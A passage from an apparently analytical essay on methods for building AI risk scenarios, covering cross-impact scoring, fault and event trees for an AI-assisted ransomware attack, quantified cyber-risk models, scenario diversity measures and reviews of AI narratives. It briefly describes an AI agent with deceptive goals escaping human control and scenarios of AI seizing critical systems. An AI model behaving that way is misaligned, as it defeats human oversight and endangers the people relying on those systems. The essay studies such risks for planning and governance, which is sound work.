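| The economy grows | +1 | | −1 |
| The economy stagnates | −1 | | +1 |
| The powers are rivals | +2 | −1 | |
| The powers cooperate | −2 | +1 | |

The reasoning behind the scores is that rivals spend heavily on AI, while cooperating powers agree to limit it. Fast progress makes the economy grow but also makes each power afraid of falling behind. Trade barriers between rivals hold back growth.

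A combination is consistent if every chosen state receives at least as much support from the other chosen states as any alternative would. In symbols, if *zᵢ* is the chosen state of factor *i*, and *C*(*zᵢ*, *x*) is the support it gives to state *x*, then for every factor *j* and every alternative *x* of that factor,

Σ *C*(*zᵢ*, *zⱼ*) ≥ Σ *C*(*zᵢ*, *x*), summing over all *i* other than *j*.

With the scores in this table, that means adding up a column and checking the sign. Consider fast AI, a growing economy and rivalry:

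- Fast AI gets +1 from growth and +2 from rivalry, a total of +3.
- Growth gets +2 from fast AI and −1 from rivalry, a total of +1.
- Rivalry gets +2 from fast AI and −1 from growth, a total of +1.

All three totals are positive, so the combination is consistent. If the powers cooperate instead, growth has a total of +3, but fast AI has +1 − 2 = −1, so slow progress would fit better. Rivalry still has a total of +1, so cooperation has −1 and doesn't fit either. This combination is therefore inconsistent. Of the eight combinations, the only other consistent one is slow AI, a stagnating economy and cooperation.

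Morphological analysis would probably have kept all eight, because no two of these states are impossible together. The balance method also requires the rest of the scenario to give each development a reason to happen. An author can also use it to find what a scenario is missing. For example, someone could argue that cooperation need not slow AI down and that fast AI need not turn the powers into rivals. If both of those scores were 0, the pleasant future would pass. The Centre for Future Generations' Licensed Utopia explains how cooperation could avoid slowing AI down, through a treaty under which licensed companies carry on.

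Climate researchers have also applied the method to the building blocks of the SSPs. They scored how factors such as population, income and education affect one another, then looked for consistent combinations. The SSP designers had worked in the opposite order, choosing the two questions first and then looking for societies to match. The 2020 reviewers recommended techniques like this scoring method for moving beyond scenario sets built on two axes.

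One drawback of the method is that someone must judge every score, and there are 24 scores for three factors with two states each and 810 for ten factors with three states each. A consistent combination is also not necessarily a likely one. Revolutions and wars often begin when developments don't support each other, and an analyst who applied the method strictly would delete those combinations. The scores also have no dates, so the method cannot be used to show why a bomb in 1932 would have mattered differently from one in 1945. It works best as a check on storylines that people have already drafted.

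### The case against a common set

In *Solving science conundrums in the climate-nature-equity polycrisis with integrated transformative scenarios*, Pereira, Gibson and colleagues (2026) argue that shared scenario frameworks and the models behind them often reproduce today's institutions, a more basic problem than a missing technology. A typical scenario changes the energy supply while companies, governments and the pursuit of growth stay much as they are. Such a scenario can be inconsistent, they argue, if fossil fuels disappear but the economic structures that depend on them remain.

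The team mapped 197 models to see what researchers work with. About half are integrated assessment models, Earth system models, or equilibrium models of the whole economy. Integrated assessment models tend to represent a region as a single rational decision-maker, and they have trouble with abrupt change. The team counted only four agent-based models, in which many different people or firms respond to each other.

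These habits matter for AI too, because a model with one decision-maker per region treats a worker who loses her job to an AI system and the investor who gains from it as the same person. It records only that the region has become richer. Researchers could add AI to such a model and still miss the loss of bargaining power that Kulveit and colleagues fear in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

Two of the critics, Keywan Riahi and Detlef van Vuuren, helped to build the climate framework. They were also among the 2020 reviewers, who had found gaps in it too. For example, none of the SSPs includes low or zero growth in rich countries, and an initiative that started from SSP1 found no scenario that met all of the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals.

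Hunter and O'Neill (2014) made the main argument for a common set earlier, in *Enhancing engagement between the population, environment, and climate research communities*. They point out that local studies are hard to generalise if each one makes its own assumptions, and that the SSPs can give them a common basis. Pereira and colleagues want a variety of complementary approaches, which would make results harder to compare.

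For population and income, the common set is worth using despite its faults, because researchers can extend it or add a sixth storyline while the first five remain available for comparison. The 2020 reviewers wanted the numbers updated at least every five years but the storylines kept more stable, since results from before and after a revision are difficult to compare. But the British government's description of weak AI was out of date in less than three years. A common set that included AI in any detail would need revising so often that studies a few years apart would no longer share the same assumptions.

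## Risk models that turn a storyline into steps with probabilities

Engineers have attached probabilities to accident storylines for decades, because deciding whether a reactor is safe enough requires knowing how likely an accident is as well as how it would happen. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that AI developers should do the same. They define risk modelling as both setting out the causal path from a hazard to a harm and estimating how likely and how severe that harm is. For example, the hazard might be an AI model that writes convincing scam messages, and the harm might be the money that victims lose. A test score for the model's writing is only one input to the estimate, because it doesn't show how many criminals would use the model or whom they would target.

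### One attack drawn three ways

Suppose criminals use AI to break into a company's network, encrypt its files and demand a ransom. The probabilities in this example are invented.

A fault tree starts from a bad event and works backwards to its causes. Suppose the event is a break-in to a company's computer systems during the year, which can happen by two routes. In one, an employee gives away a password in reply to an AI-written message (probability 0.4) and the company asks for no second proof of identity (0.25). In the other, the AI finds a flaw in the company's software (0.2) and the company has not yet installed the repair (0.5). Both parts of a route are necessary, so their probabilities are multiplied, giving 0.1 for each route. Either route is enough, so the probability of a break-in is 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.19, where the subtraction avoids double-counting years in which both routes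 work. Engineers call each route a minimal cut set, meaning a set of failures that together cause the event and are all needed to do so. These sets show which repairs matter most. For instance, requiring a second proof of identity would close the first route completely.

An event tree starts from the break-in and works forwards. The probability that staff notice the intruders before the encryption starts is 0.5. If they don't, the backups either work (0.8) or fail (0.2). Half of all break-ins therefore do little damage, 40 per cent put the company offline for some days, and 10 per cent destroy data for good. Multiplying the yearly probability of a break-in (0.19) by 0.1 gives a yearly probability of permanent data loss of about 2 per cent. A bow-tie diagram puts the fault tree and the event tree on either side of the central event. Touzet and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that escapes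 human control, with deceptive goals among the causes and an internationally coordinated shutdown among the barriers to further harm.

A Bayesian network can show that a better AI model would both write better messages and find more flaws, which neither tree shows. In this diagram, each event or condition is a node, arrows run from influences to what they affect, and each node has a table of probabilities for every combination of its influences. The model's ability would be one node with arrows to both the message and the flaw. When a new test shows that the model is more capable than expected, analysts change that node and recalculate the rest.

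Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that standard Bayesian networks cannot contain loops. This makes it hard to include a criminal group that spends its ransoms on further attacks, unless analysts add a separate set of nodes for each period. Cross-impact balance analysis allows loops but gives no probabilities.

### Why separate estimates don't multiply

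Suppose two studies begin with the same theft of an AI model, which has a probability of 0.5. In one, criminals use the stolen model to shut down hospitals, and in the other they use it to attack the power grid. If the theft happens, each attack has a probability of 0.1, independently of the other, so each study reports a 5 per cent chance of its attack. The chance of both attacks is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.5 per cent. Multiplying the two reported figures gives only 0.25 per cent. An emergency service that can cope with either attack but not both would underestimate its risk by half if it relied on that figure.

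The error is easy to miss because correcting it hardly changes the chance of at least one attack (9.5 per cent instead of 9.75). But if the hospitals go down, the theft that both attacks depend on must have happened, so the probability of an attack on the grid rises from 5 to 10 per cent.

Steps within one storyline can also have a common cause. Suppose one study finds that half of all attackers can get past a login, and another finds that half of all attackers can spread through a network if they start inside it. Multiplying the two gives a 25 per cent chance that an attacker completes both steps. But if half of the attackers are skilled and succeed at each step nine times in ten, while the others succeed one time in ten, the studies would report the same averages and 41 per cent of attackers would complete both steps (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1). Most attackers who pass the login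 are skilled, so the second study's average doesn't apply to them. As with the conjunction problem, an analyst has to estimate the second probability assuming that the first step has happened.

According to Jackson and colleagues, most current AI risk models assume that their parameters are independent, an assumption they call "rarely justified". A model with *n* parameters has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that might be linked, so five parameters have 10 pairs and ten have 45. Estimating every link can add so many guesses that the result becomes less certain, which is a good reason to keep models small. Insurers already face linked risks. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) notes that one cyberattack can now hit many organisations at once, which leaves an insurer with many claims from a single cause.

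### Scenarios that a regulator prescribes

Touzet and colleagues compared risk modelling in five industries and found that all five combine deterministic and probabilistic analysis. In a deterministic analysis, engineers assume that a particular severe accident happens, often with a further problem such as a failed safety system, and check whether the design stays within fixed limits. In a probabilistic analysis, they identify as many possible accidents as they can and estimate how likely and how harmful each would be.

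| Industry | Prescribed cases | What firms or engineers work out themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Severe accidents such as a major coolant pipe breaking | Thousands of accident sequences with probabilities |
| Aviation | An engine failing at the worst moment of take-off | Hazards of each design, rated for likelihood and severity |
| Cybersecurity | No standard list of attacks in the comparison, only shared categories of threat | Attacks on their own systems, planned from the attacker's side |
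| Finance | Regulators' stress tests, such as a severe recession | The probability of losses of different sizes |
| Submarines (US Navy) | Flooding, from which the boat must be able to recover | Hazards such as fires, traced with fault and event trees but usually without probabilities |

When a regulator sets a standard list of scenarios, applicants must reuse them. A company that wants a reactor licence cannot replace the broken pipe on the list with an accident that its design handles better. Because every applicant works through the same scenario, the regulator can compare the results. Britain's health department, by contrast, was free to leave out two of the government's five AI scenarios.

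Everyone who uses a shared set of scenarios also inherits its gaps. In 1979, a series of equipment failures and human errors led to the accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant. Traditional deterministic analysis was poor at predicting accidents of this kind. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 had already combined fault trees with event trees to find them, but the industry came to rely on this method much more after the accident. The accident therefore changed how engineers searched for scenarios, which was more useful than adding one more accident to the list.

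Aviation made a similar move between the late 1990s and the 2010s, after the industry recognised that following every design rule did not prevent accidents caused by people, procedures and technology interacting. In cybersecurity, scenarios go out of date quickly because attackers adapt to each new defence, and firms learn less from incidents elsewhere than they could because many victims keep quiet. Touzet and colleagues do not describe how particular incidents changed the scenarios used in finance or on submarines.

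AI developers have no such list yet. The EU's Code of Practice calls for the makers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modelling methods but, as Jackson and colleagues observe, doesn't define them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to write their own detailed threat scenarios. If one company models ransomware and another models espionage, their results don't show which company's AI is more dangerous.

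Touzet and colleagues doubt that anyone could write a complete list of accidents for AI, because the same model can be used in countless settings, may acquire unexpected abilities, and can find ways around safety rules. They still want firm guarantees against the worst harms, so they call for research into AI systems that developers can prove are safe. An incomplete list can still be worth requiring. If every developer had to model the same ransomware attack on a hospital, regulators could compare the answers, and developers would still have to look for other dangers. Passing would not prove that a model was safe, and regulators would have to say so.

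Developers could also share smaller parts of risk models. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of real attackers' methods, gives cybersecurity analysts a common set of steps. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, know of no equivalent for biological weapons or loss of control.

### Nine cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine quantified models on that catalogue, from amateur phishing to espionage by leading states. Each model calculates

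expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The probability of success is itself the product of the probabilities of the attack's steps. To avoid the error described above, the team asked for each step's probability assuming the previous step had succeeded.

The team chose its scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method, much as in morphological analysis. It then removed combinations that were unrealistic, that were too similar to others, or in which it expected AI to make little difference. It also favoured attacks that had been common in the past.

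The numbers came from three kinds of source:

- For a baseline without useful AI, the team used police and government data, security companies' reports and case studies, and had one expert review each model.
- For ransomware attacks on small companies, it approached 43 cybersecurity experts, of whom nine took part. They estimated how each factor would change if criminals had an AI that could solve particular test problems. Each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. They then discussed their answers and estimated again.
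- For the other eight models, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the estimates in the roles of five invented experts, and one human expert checked them.

The team turned each range into a probability distribution and ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for every factor, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times. Each run used only one expert's estimates, so that a pessimist's high figures were not mixed with other experts' lower ones.

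In seven of the nine models, the best AI of October 2025 raised the expected damage, most of all for amateur phishing. The team had already removed attacks where it expected AI to have little effect, so this proportion can't be generalized to all kinds of cyberattack. Damage rose further when the team assumed an AI that could solve every problem in the two tests it used. BIS has since described a "step change" in the cyber abilities of leading models, so the October 2025 results are probably too low for current models.

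In the other two models, espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to *reduce* the damage. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might mislead or hinder such capable attackers. They also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which can lower the average even if the estimator doesn't think attacks have become less harmful. For example, if nine attacks in ten cost $1 million and the tenth costs $50 million, the average is $5.9 million. A narrow range around $1 million would lower that average by more than 80 per cent.

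In the small-company model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by up to 70 per cent. The model multiplies its factors together, so halving three of them cuts the total to an eighth, and the two groups' estimates of the increase in damage could differ more than tenfold. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. Their models also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders add no new defences in response.

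### One computer worm

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, covers only malicious software that spreads by itself and destroys data, as NotPetya did. It combines historical cases with a model of attackers' ability, their willingness and the resulting damage. GovAI also ran a small pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters.

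The main bottleneck is what GovAI calls an "elite exploit", which breaks into widely used software, spreads without anyone clicking on anything, and gives the attacker extensive control. If AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop one, the additional damage could plausibly reach billions of dollars a year. When respondents assumed the capability was widely available, their median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

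These figures are conditional, so they do not predict that AI will provide the capability. GovAI warns that they are highly uncertain, and the respondents disagreed about which safeguards would help most. The model is still useful to a company deciding what to test, because it identifies one ability to look for.

### Do the numbers look firmer than they are?

An expert's guess looks more reliable after a simulation has turned it into a precise number. Touzet and colleagues warn of "quantitative bias", the habit of giving numbers too much weight because they seem precise. Jackson and colleagues add that extra detail can create a "false sense of accuracy" when data are poor, and that nobody can check the models against catastrophes that have not happened. Several of these critics work at SaferAI, the organisation behind the nine cyber models, so they are partly criticising their own work.

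The nine human experts' estimates partly support this worry. If the experts had judged their own uncertainty well, they should have given wider ranges for estimates further from the group's average. The correlation between range width and distance from the average varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently without noticing.

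Murray and colleagues reply that published numbers let experts find the exact point on which they disagree. Two people who both call a risk "serious" may not notice that they disagree, but if one expects 50 attackers and the other 500, they know what evidence to look for. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* suspected that experts would do better if asked directly for the yearly damage. That may be true, but a single total would give critics much less to correct.

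The reply is convincing for steps that someone can test, such as by comparing novice hackers with and without AI in a trial. It is much weaker for estimates of the damage from an unprecedented attack, where a correction may only replace one guess with another. It also depends on someone updating the model when a more capable AI or a new kind of attack appears, and the workshop's experts worried that the field lacks the resources to keep up.

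Decision-makers can allow for this by relying less on exact figures. Touzet and colleagues describe a method that sorts risks into broad bands of likelihood and severity, which are less precise than a dollar figure. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing several models, because two models with different damage estimates may still identify the same safeguard as preventing the most damage. I would trust that ranking much more than the dollar amounts, provided the models do not all take their estimates from the same few experts.

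## Measuring how different the scenarios in a set are

A set of scenarios is useful for contrast only if its members really differ. The UK government's experts decided whether scenarios differed by voting, while Carlsen, Eriksson and colleagues (2016) proposed calculating the difference in *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces*. They saw two common faults in scenario sets. Some are conservative, with every scenario close to business as usual, and others are unbalanced, with an arbitrary mix of cautious and extreme scenarios.

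Scenario Diversity Analysis begins like morphological analysis, with a list of factors and the states each can take. It then measures how much the scenarios differ from one another and searches for the set of feasible scenarios that differ most. Its developers tried it on the storylines behind the emissions scenarios of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, and found that the storylines were less diverse than they could have been.

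### Three scenarios and four factors

The simplest way to measure distance is to count the factors on which two scenarios differ. In symbols,

*d*(*a*, *b*) = Σ *wᵢ* [*aᵢ* ≠ *bᵢ*]

where *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the states of factor *i* in scenarios *a* and *b*, *wᵢ* is the weight of that factor, and the bracket equals 1 if the states differ and 0 if they match. With every weight set to 1, this is known as the Hamming distance. Engineers use it too. For example, *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses the average Hamming distance between sequences of actions as one score for the diversity of simulated driving tests.

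Suppose an analyst describes each scenario by four yes-or-no factors: AI does most AI research, most firms use AI, anyone can download the best models, and the great powers are rivals. Scenario 1111 has a yes for all four, and 1110 differs only in that the great powers cooperate.

| Set | Distances between pairs | Average | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1111, 1110, 0000 | 1, 4, 3 | 2.67 | 1 |
| 1111, 0011, 0000 | 2, 4, 2 | 2.67 | 2 |

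Replacing 1110 with 0011 leaves the average distance unchanged but doubles the smallest. The average did not show that two of the three scenarios in the first set were nearly the same.

Both sets have the highest possible average distance, so an analyst who chose by average alone would have no reason to prefer the second. Each factor has only two states, so at least two of the three scenarios must share a state, and the factor can separate at most two of the three pairs. Four factors therefore give a total distance of at most 8, which both sets reach. Three distances that add up to 8 cannot all be 3 or more, so a smallest distance of 2 is also the best possible.

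The near-duplicate still has some value. In the second set, five of the 16 possible futures differ from the nearest scenario on two factors. In the first set only three do, because 1110 is close to mixed futures such as 1100 and 1010. Spreading scenarios out therefore does not necessarily make them better at representing the futures between them.

Carlsen, Talebian and colleagues (2024) applied the method to six major sets in *Diversity in global environmental scenario sets*. They found that the sets were relatively diverse, and they also found a related trade-off, in which covering more of the possible futures can add redundancy. An extra scenario can cover more futures, but it can never increase the smallest distance between any two scenarios in the set.

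### Testing a language model on the climate pathways

Henrik Carlsen, who had helped to develop the method, also tested whether a language model could judge diversity. In *AI Assisted Scenario Building for Sustainable Development*, a short brief for a United Nations forum, Carlsen (2024) observes that most scenarios about sustainable development fit one of six archetypes, or groups of similar scenarios, such as business as usual or regional competition. Carlsen wanted to know whether AI could help people think beyond these archetypes.

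He calculated the distance between every pair of the five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs). The table lists the pairs from the closest to the furthest apart.

| Distance | Pairs of pathways |
|---|---|
| 2.2 | SSP2 and SSP4 |
| 3.7 | SSP1 and SSP2; SSP3 and SSP4 |
| 3.9 | SSP1 and SSP4; SSP1 and SSP5; SSP2 and SSP3 |
| 4.6 | SSP2 and SSP5 |
| 4.8 | SSP4 and SSP5 |
| 5.5 | SSP3 and SSP5 |
| 5.6 | SSP1 and SSP3 |

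The distances have decimals, so they are not simple counts of differing factors. Readers can compare the distances but cannot check them, because the brief does not give the formula, the factors or the weights.

The average distance between pathways is about 4.2, almost twice the distance between SSP2 (middle of the road) and SSP4 (inequality). Removing SSP2 would raise the smallest distance in the set from 2.2 to 3.7. SSP2 is the pathway that researchers use most. Although it adds little diversity, many of them have a good reason to keep it because they want a middle case for comparison.

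Carlsen then asked ChatGPT 3.5 to compare the texts qualitatively. It grouped SSP2 with SSP4 and SSP1 with SSP5, and rated SSP3 the most dissimilar. SSP2 and SSP4 are indeed the closest pair. SSP1 is the nearest neighbour of SSP5, but is itself slightly closer to SSP2. On average, SSP3 is the second most distant pathway, just behind SSP5. Carlsen concluded that the chatbot had done relatively well. The whole exercise took him less than 15 minutes.

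His numbers support a slightly stronger conclusion. Of the 15 ways to divide five scenarios into two pairs and a leftover, ChatGPT's grouping has the smallest total distance within its pairs, at 2.2 + 3.9 = 6.1. The next smallest total is 7.4. ChatGPT's explanation was less convincing. It described both SSP1 and SSP5 as focused on sustainable development, although SSP5 is a world of fossil-fuelled growth, and it may have been matching the wording of the texts.

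This was also a single conversation about famous storylines, and ChatGPT's training data probably included other people's comparisons of them. ChatGPT only judged existing scenarios, and a model may be able to recognise that two storylines are alike without being able to write a sixth that differs from all of them. Carlsen himself worried about transparency, since nobody can trace how a chatbot reached its answer or be sure of getting the same answer again.

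### Generating chains of events with Polyscene

A distance measure can choose between scenarios, but somebody still has to write them. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Polyscene*, automate that step by treating scenario planning as a search for sequences of events with different endings. Their program uses formal logic instead of a language model, and works as follows:

1. The analyst describes the present situation, lists the events that could happen, and states what each event requires and changes. The analyst also states what each actor wants.
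2. The analyst chooses the drivers, meaning the factors whose final states distinguish one scenario from another, and sets a maximum number of events.
3. The program looks for chains of events that contain no contradictions, give each actor a reason for its actions and connect the events causally. A chain must also affect something the organisation cares about and end differently from what it expects.
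4. For each combination of final driver states that such a chain can reach, the program keeps one chain.

A simplified oil crisis illustrates this. Its drivers are whether the producers' cartel stays united and whether the region is at war. In one chain, war breaks out, the United States resupplies Israel, and the cartel imposes an embargo. The program rejects a version in which the cartel then splits, because a divided cartel could not maintain the embargo. Only 14 chains of up to three events are possible, including one with no events, and the program returns two scenarios.

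The first full test covered China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. These six countries form 15 pairs, and each pair could end at war or at peace, which gives 2¹⁵, or 32,768, combinations. Starting from news data up to the end of 2020 and allowing five events, the program found eight scenarios. Five different pairs were at war in at least one of them. Three of these five pairs exchanged attacks by the start of 2026 (Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States), while none of the ten pairs that the program left at peace did.

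The program improved only slightly on its starting data, which already classed seven pairs as hostile or tense, including all three that went to war. Naming those seven would also have caught every war, with two more false alarms than the program gave. The researchers ran the test after the events and present it as an illustration, not as an independent trial.

The storylines were less accurate than the endings. In the scenario that ends with only Iran and the United States at war, Iran attacks first, whereas in June 2025 the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites and Iran retaliated. Before the Russian invasion, the program has Ukraine ask Iran for support, even though the starting data list the two as hostile. A reader would learn from such a scenario that a war was possible but could be misled about how it might begin.

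The second test concerned four shipping routes and their effects on manufacturers. For the Suez Canal, the drivers were whether the canal was closed, whether ships diverted, and whether a factory stopped production. The program correctly included the diversion of ships from the Red Sea after December 2023. But it missed the factory stoppages of January 2024, because a stoppage required at least six events in the model and the limit was five. Without stoppages, only four combinations of drivers were possible, and one of them was the expected outcome with no disruption. The program returned the other three, so it was almost certain to include the diversion.

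For the Panama Canal, the program found the right outcome, but through a blockage instead of a drought. In reality, the shipping company Maersk moved some cargo across Panama by rail, which the analysts had not included as a possible event. Abdelwahed and colleagues acknowledge that a set of scenarios reflects every choice made in building the model.

Polyscene also measures diversity by counting different endings, without measuring how different they are. Any two of its eight conflict scenarios differ on at most three of the 15 pairs, and some differ on only one. Allowing seven events raises the number of scenarios to 11, including one in which the wars in Ukraine and between Iran and the United States happen at the same time, as they did in June 2025.

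Neither test was about AI risk. The conflict model could use an existing catalogue of political events, but participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop knew of no such catalogue for loss of control. An analyst who wanted takeover scenarios from Polyscene would have to write a catalogue first, and would probably take many of its events from existing stories.

### Simulated agents and 103 risks

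Language models do not need such a catalogue. *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) used simulated participants based on language models to work out how four AI products could affect society: a chatbot companion, an AI toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and a hypothetical app for arranging one's own death.

The agents followed the Futures Wheel, a brainstorming method in which participants list the consequences of a development, then the consequences of those consequences. In one chain, families include a griefbot in their daily conversations, relatives sue each other over its misuse, and the cases overload the courts. This chain is a small storyline, but the study counts only the resulting risks.

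The team ran the agents 30 times for each product and got 86 to 110 consequences per product. After it removed duplicates and kept only systemic consequences, meaning those that were wide-reaching for society, 103 risks remained, roughly a quarter of the original number. For comparison, 42 experts and 42 laypeople used a similar Futures Wheel and produced 89 risks. Another 290 experts rated the two lists.

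The human ideas were generally less systemic than the agents' ideas; for one product, only 24 per cent were systemic. Experts named fewer risks than the agents, but raters judged the experts' risks more likely. Laypeople raised more emotional concerns. The agents therefore widened the range of risks to include more effects on whole institutions, but left out some of the more personal concerns that people raised.

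Part of the difference may come from the study's design. The team had filtered the agents' output for systemic risks, which probably gave it an advantage on that measure. A group of 170 experts rated the agents' list, and a different group of 120 rated the humans' list. Some human participants could also ask an AI for suggestions, so the comparison was not strictly between people and AI.

A list of systemic risks can get longer without including unfamiliar ones. Thirty runs of one system are like thirty estimates with strongly correlated errors, and some of the discarded consequences were repeats. Seven leading specialists later reviewed the 85 machine-generated risks for the three less mature products and added 19 of their own, so even a long list had gaps that people could fill. Measuring the distances between the agents' ideas and the human ones would show how far the agents had moved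 beyond the human list, which counting the ideas cannot do.

Fröhling and colleagues recommend using agents for breadth and people for context and judgement. That seems reasonable for consumer products like these four. The study gives little reason to expect the same result for takeover or arms race scenarios, because the existing stories are well known and a language model could easily retell them.

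### What distance misses

The distance between two scenarios depends on the factors the analyst chose. On Clarke and Martin's three variables, for example, the distance between Part I of *What failure looks like* and Critch's Production Web is 0, although humans are more likely to survive in the first. A fourth variable for how much of human life the systems' objectives cover would separate the two.

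The weight given to each factor also affects which scenarios look most alike. If an analyst adds up the differences between the UK government's 2026 scores on all six factors, the closest scenarios are Transformation Economy and Take-Off, 8 points apart. This is strange, because one is mainly about unemployment and the other is about an AI system gaining control of critical systems. If capability counts double, the distance between them rises to 10, and the closest pair becomes Slow Burn and Open Frontier, which stay 9 points apart because they have the same low capability score. An official asked to remove the most redundant scenario would therefore choose from a different pair depending on the weight given to capability.

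Closely related factors cause a similar problem. If AI's capability largely determined how many people lost their jobs, scoring both would count much of the same difference twice. *Choosing diverse sets of plausible scenarios in multidimensional exploratory futures techniques* (Lord, Helfgott and Vervoort, 2015) therefore looks for sets that remain diverse even if people define the factors or their states somewhat differently. The result then depends less on one analyst's wording, but any factor that nobody thought of is still missing. For example, none of the Centre for Future Generations' nine parameters concerns the environment, so two futures that differ only in emissions would have a distance of 0.

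A scenario can also be far from the others without making sense. Searching for distant scenarios tends to favour extreme combinations, and an absurd one can make a set look more diverse. *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning* first keeps the combinations whose states fit together best when compared in pairs, then selects the smallest number of these that together include every state of every factor. *Scenario search* (Steinmann, Verstegen and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for sets that are diverse, plausible and comprehensive at once. Both approaches are better than maximising distance alone, but filtering for plausibility reintroduces the analysts' opinions about what can happen. For example, the Centre's exclusion rules had removed slow futures, and no measure of distance would restore them.

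A small distance between scenarios can matter a great deal to a decision-maker. The two endings of the Centre's Take-off scenario diverge on only one of nine factors, alignment, but that factor decides whether humans live in abundance or lose control. *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches* (Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues, 2016) therefore combines diversity with a search for scenarios in which a proposed policy fails. A safety plan that works only if the systems are honest would fail in one ending and succeed in the other, so an official testing the plan needs both endings.

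## What literature reviews show about dominant narratives

Distance measures only compare scenarios within one set, so they cannot show whether a few narratives dominate writing about AI risk as a whole. Avin had this worry about AI stories in general. Finding out requires reading across the literature, which several teams have tried to do.

A narrative can dominate by appearing in more texts than its rivals, by having more independent origins (more authors arrived at it without taking it from each other), or by having more influence on decisions such as laws and research budgets. A narrative that leads in one of these ways may not lead in the others. If fifty bloggers copy a plot from one novel, the plot appears in many texts but has a single origin, and one memo that a minister acts on can have more influence than all fifty blog posts.

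### Fifty-nine computing papers

Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios in Computing Research*, reviewed how computer scientists use scenarios. They searched the Association for Computing Machinery's digital library for titles and abstracts from January 2015 to January 2025 containing terms such as "scenario building", "speculative design" and "what-if scenario". Of the 555 records they found, they kept the 59 that were full research articles in English and used scenarios to explore the future of an emerging technology. Many of the rejected papers used "scenario" in another sense, such as the traffic situations in which engineers test a self-driving car.

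Computer scientists published about two such papers a year until 2020 and 15 in 2024. Of the 59 papers, 21 were mainly about AI, and all but one of those 21 came out in 2022 or later.

Most of the papers were not mainly about risk. Researchers used scenarios in 22 papers to learn what users and other affected people need and value, in 12 to help marginalised groups imagine their own technological futures, in ten to provoke ethical reflection, and in five to explore reactions to new devices. They used scenarios to anticipate threats in only ten papers. Four of those were about AI and, judging by their titles, none is about an AI takeover. One of these four compares human experts with language models in a war game.

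Experts alone wrote the scenarios in 29 papers, experts and laypeople together in 16, laypeople alone in 12, and language models in two. Laypeople also took part in other ways, such as rating scenarios or discussing them in workshops. But participants could only give feedback in 21 papers, and they controlled both the process and its results in only five. The people a technology might harm seldom had the main say in scenarios about its dangers. Laypeople were the sole writers in only one of the ten papers on threats and worked with experts on four more, whereas they were the sole writers in half of the papers on marginalised groups.

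The review cannot show how often researchers reuse earlier scenarios, because Barnett and colleagues recorded features such as the technology, the writers, the medium and the purpose, but not a scenario's origin. Some reuse is still visible. One paper uses the television series *Black Mirror* to teach ethics to computing students. In another, three of the reviewers had a language model write scenarios about a rule in the European Union's AI Act, and later reused them when asking laypeople for policy ideas.

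The review covers only one society's library, so it also leaves out AI 2027 and the scenarios from the British government and the OECD. It is therefore good evidence about methods in computing research, but not about which AI risk narrative is most common.

### Three manifestos

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) examines narratives directly. It distinguishes people who fear that AI will end humanity, people who want to accelerate AI development, and critical scholars who study the harm AI already does. One text represents each group: *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI); *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the investor Marc Andreessen; and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). The table summarises how the texts differ on the study's four dimensions.

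| Dimension | Existential risk (MIRI) | Acceleration (Andreessen) | Present harms (DAIR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The future | AI wipes out humanity unless governments halt or restrict it | Growth and abundance, perhaps beyond Earth | Technology that serves marginalised communities |
| Social order | Whoever owns the AI gains briefly, then everyone loses | Entrepreneurs lead, and markets spread the benefits | Communities lead and share resources fairly |
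| Science and technology | Researchers do not take the danger seriously enough | More technology can solve any material problem | Some systems do harm and should not exist, even if they work |
| Human agency | Governments can still act together | Builders can succeed if regulators leave them alone | Communities can reshape AI or reject it |

The comparison shows how much the groups disagree about what a good future would be, but it cannot show how common each view is. If a library held 90 texts about extinction, nine about acceleration and one about present harms, a researcher who picked one representative text for each view would end up with three texts, just as they would if the library held equal numbers of each. Measuring each view's share would require a random sample from a defined body of texts and classification rules that other people could apply. Oldenburg and Papyshev do not claim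 to have done this, and describe their analysis as a snapshot.

A single text can also fit its group badly. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three narratives treat AI's course as predetermined, and that some critical scholars consider reform futile. Yet MIRI asks governments to stop the technology, and DAIR wants communities to be free to refuse it. Both requests make sense only if the future can still be changed. Other members of these groups may be fatalistic, but these two texts are poor evidence of it.

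### Two samples of 81

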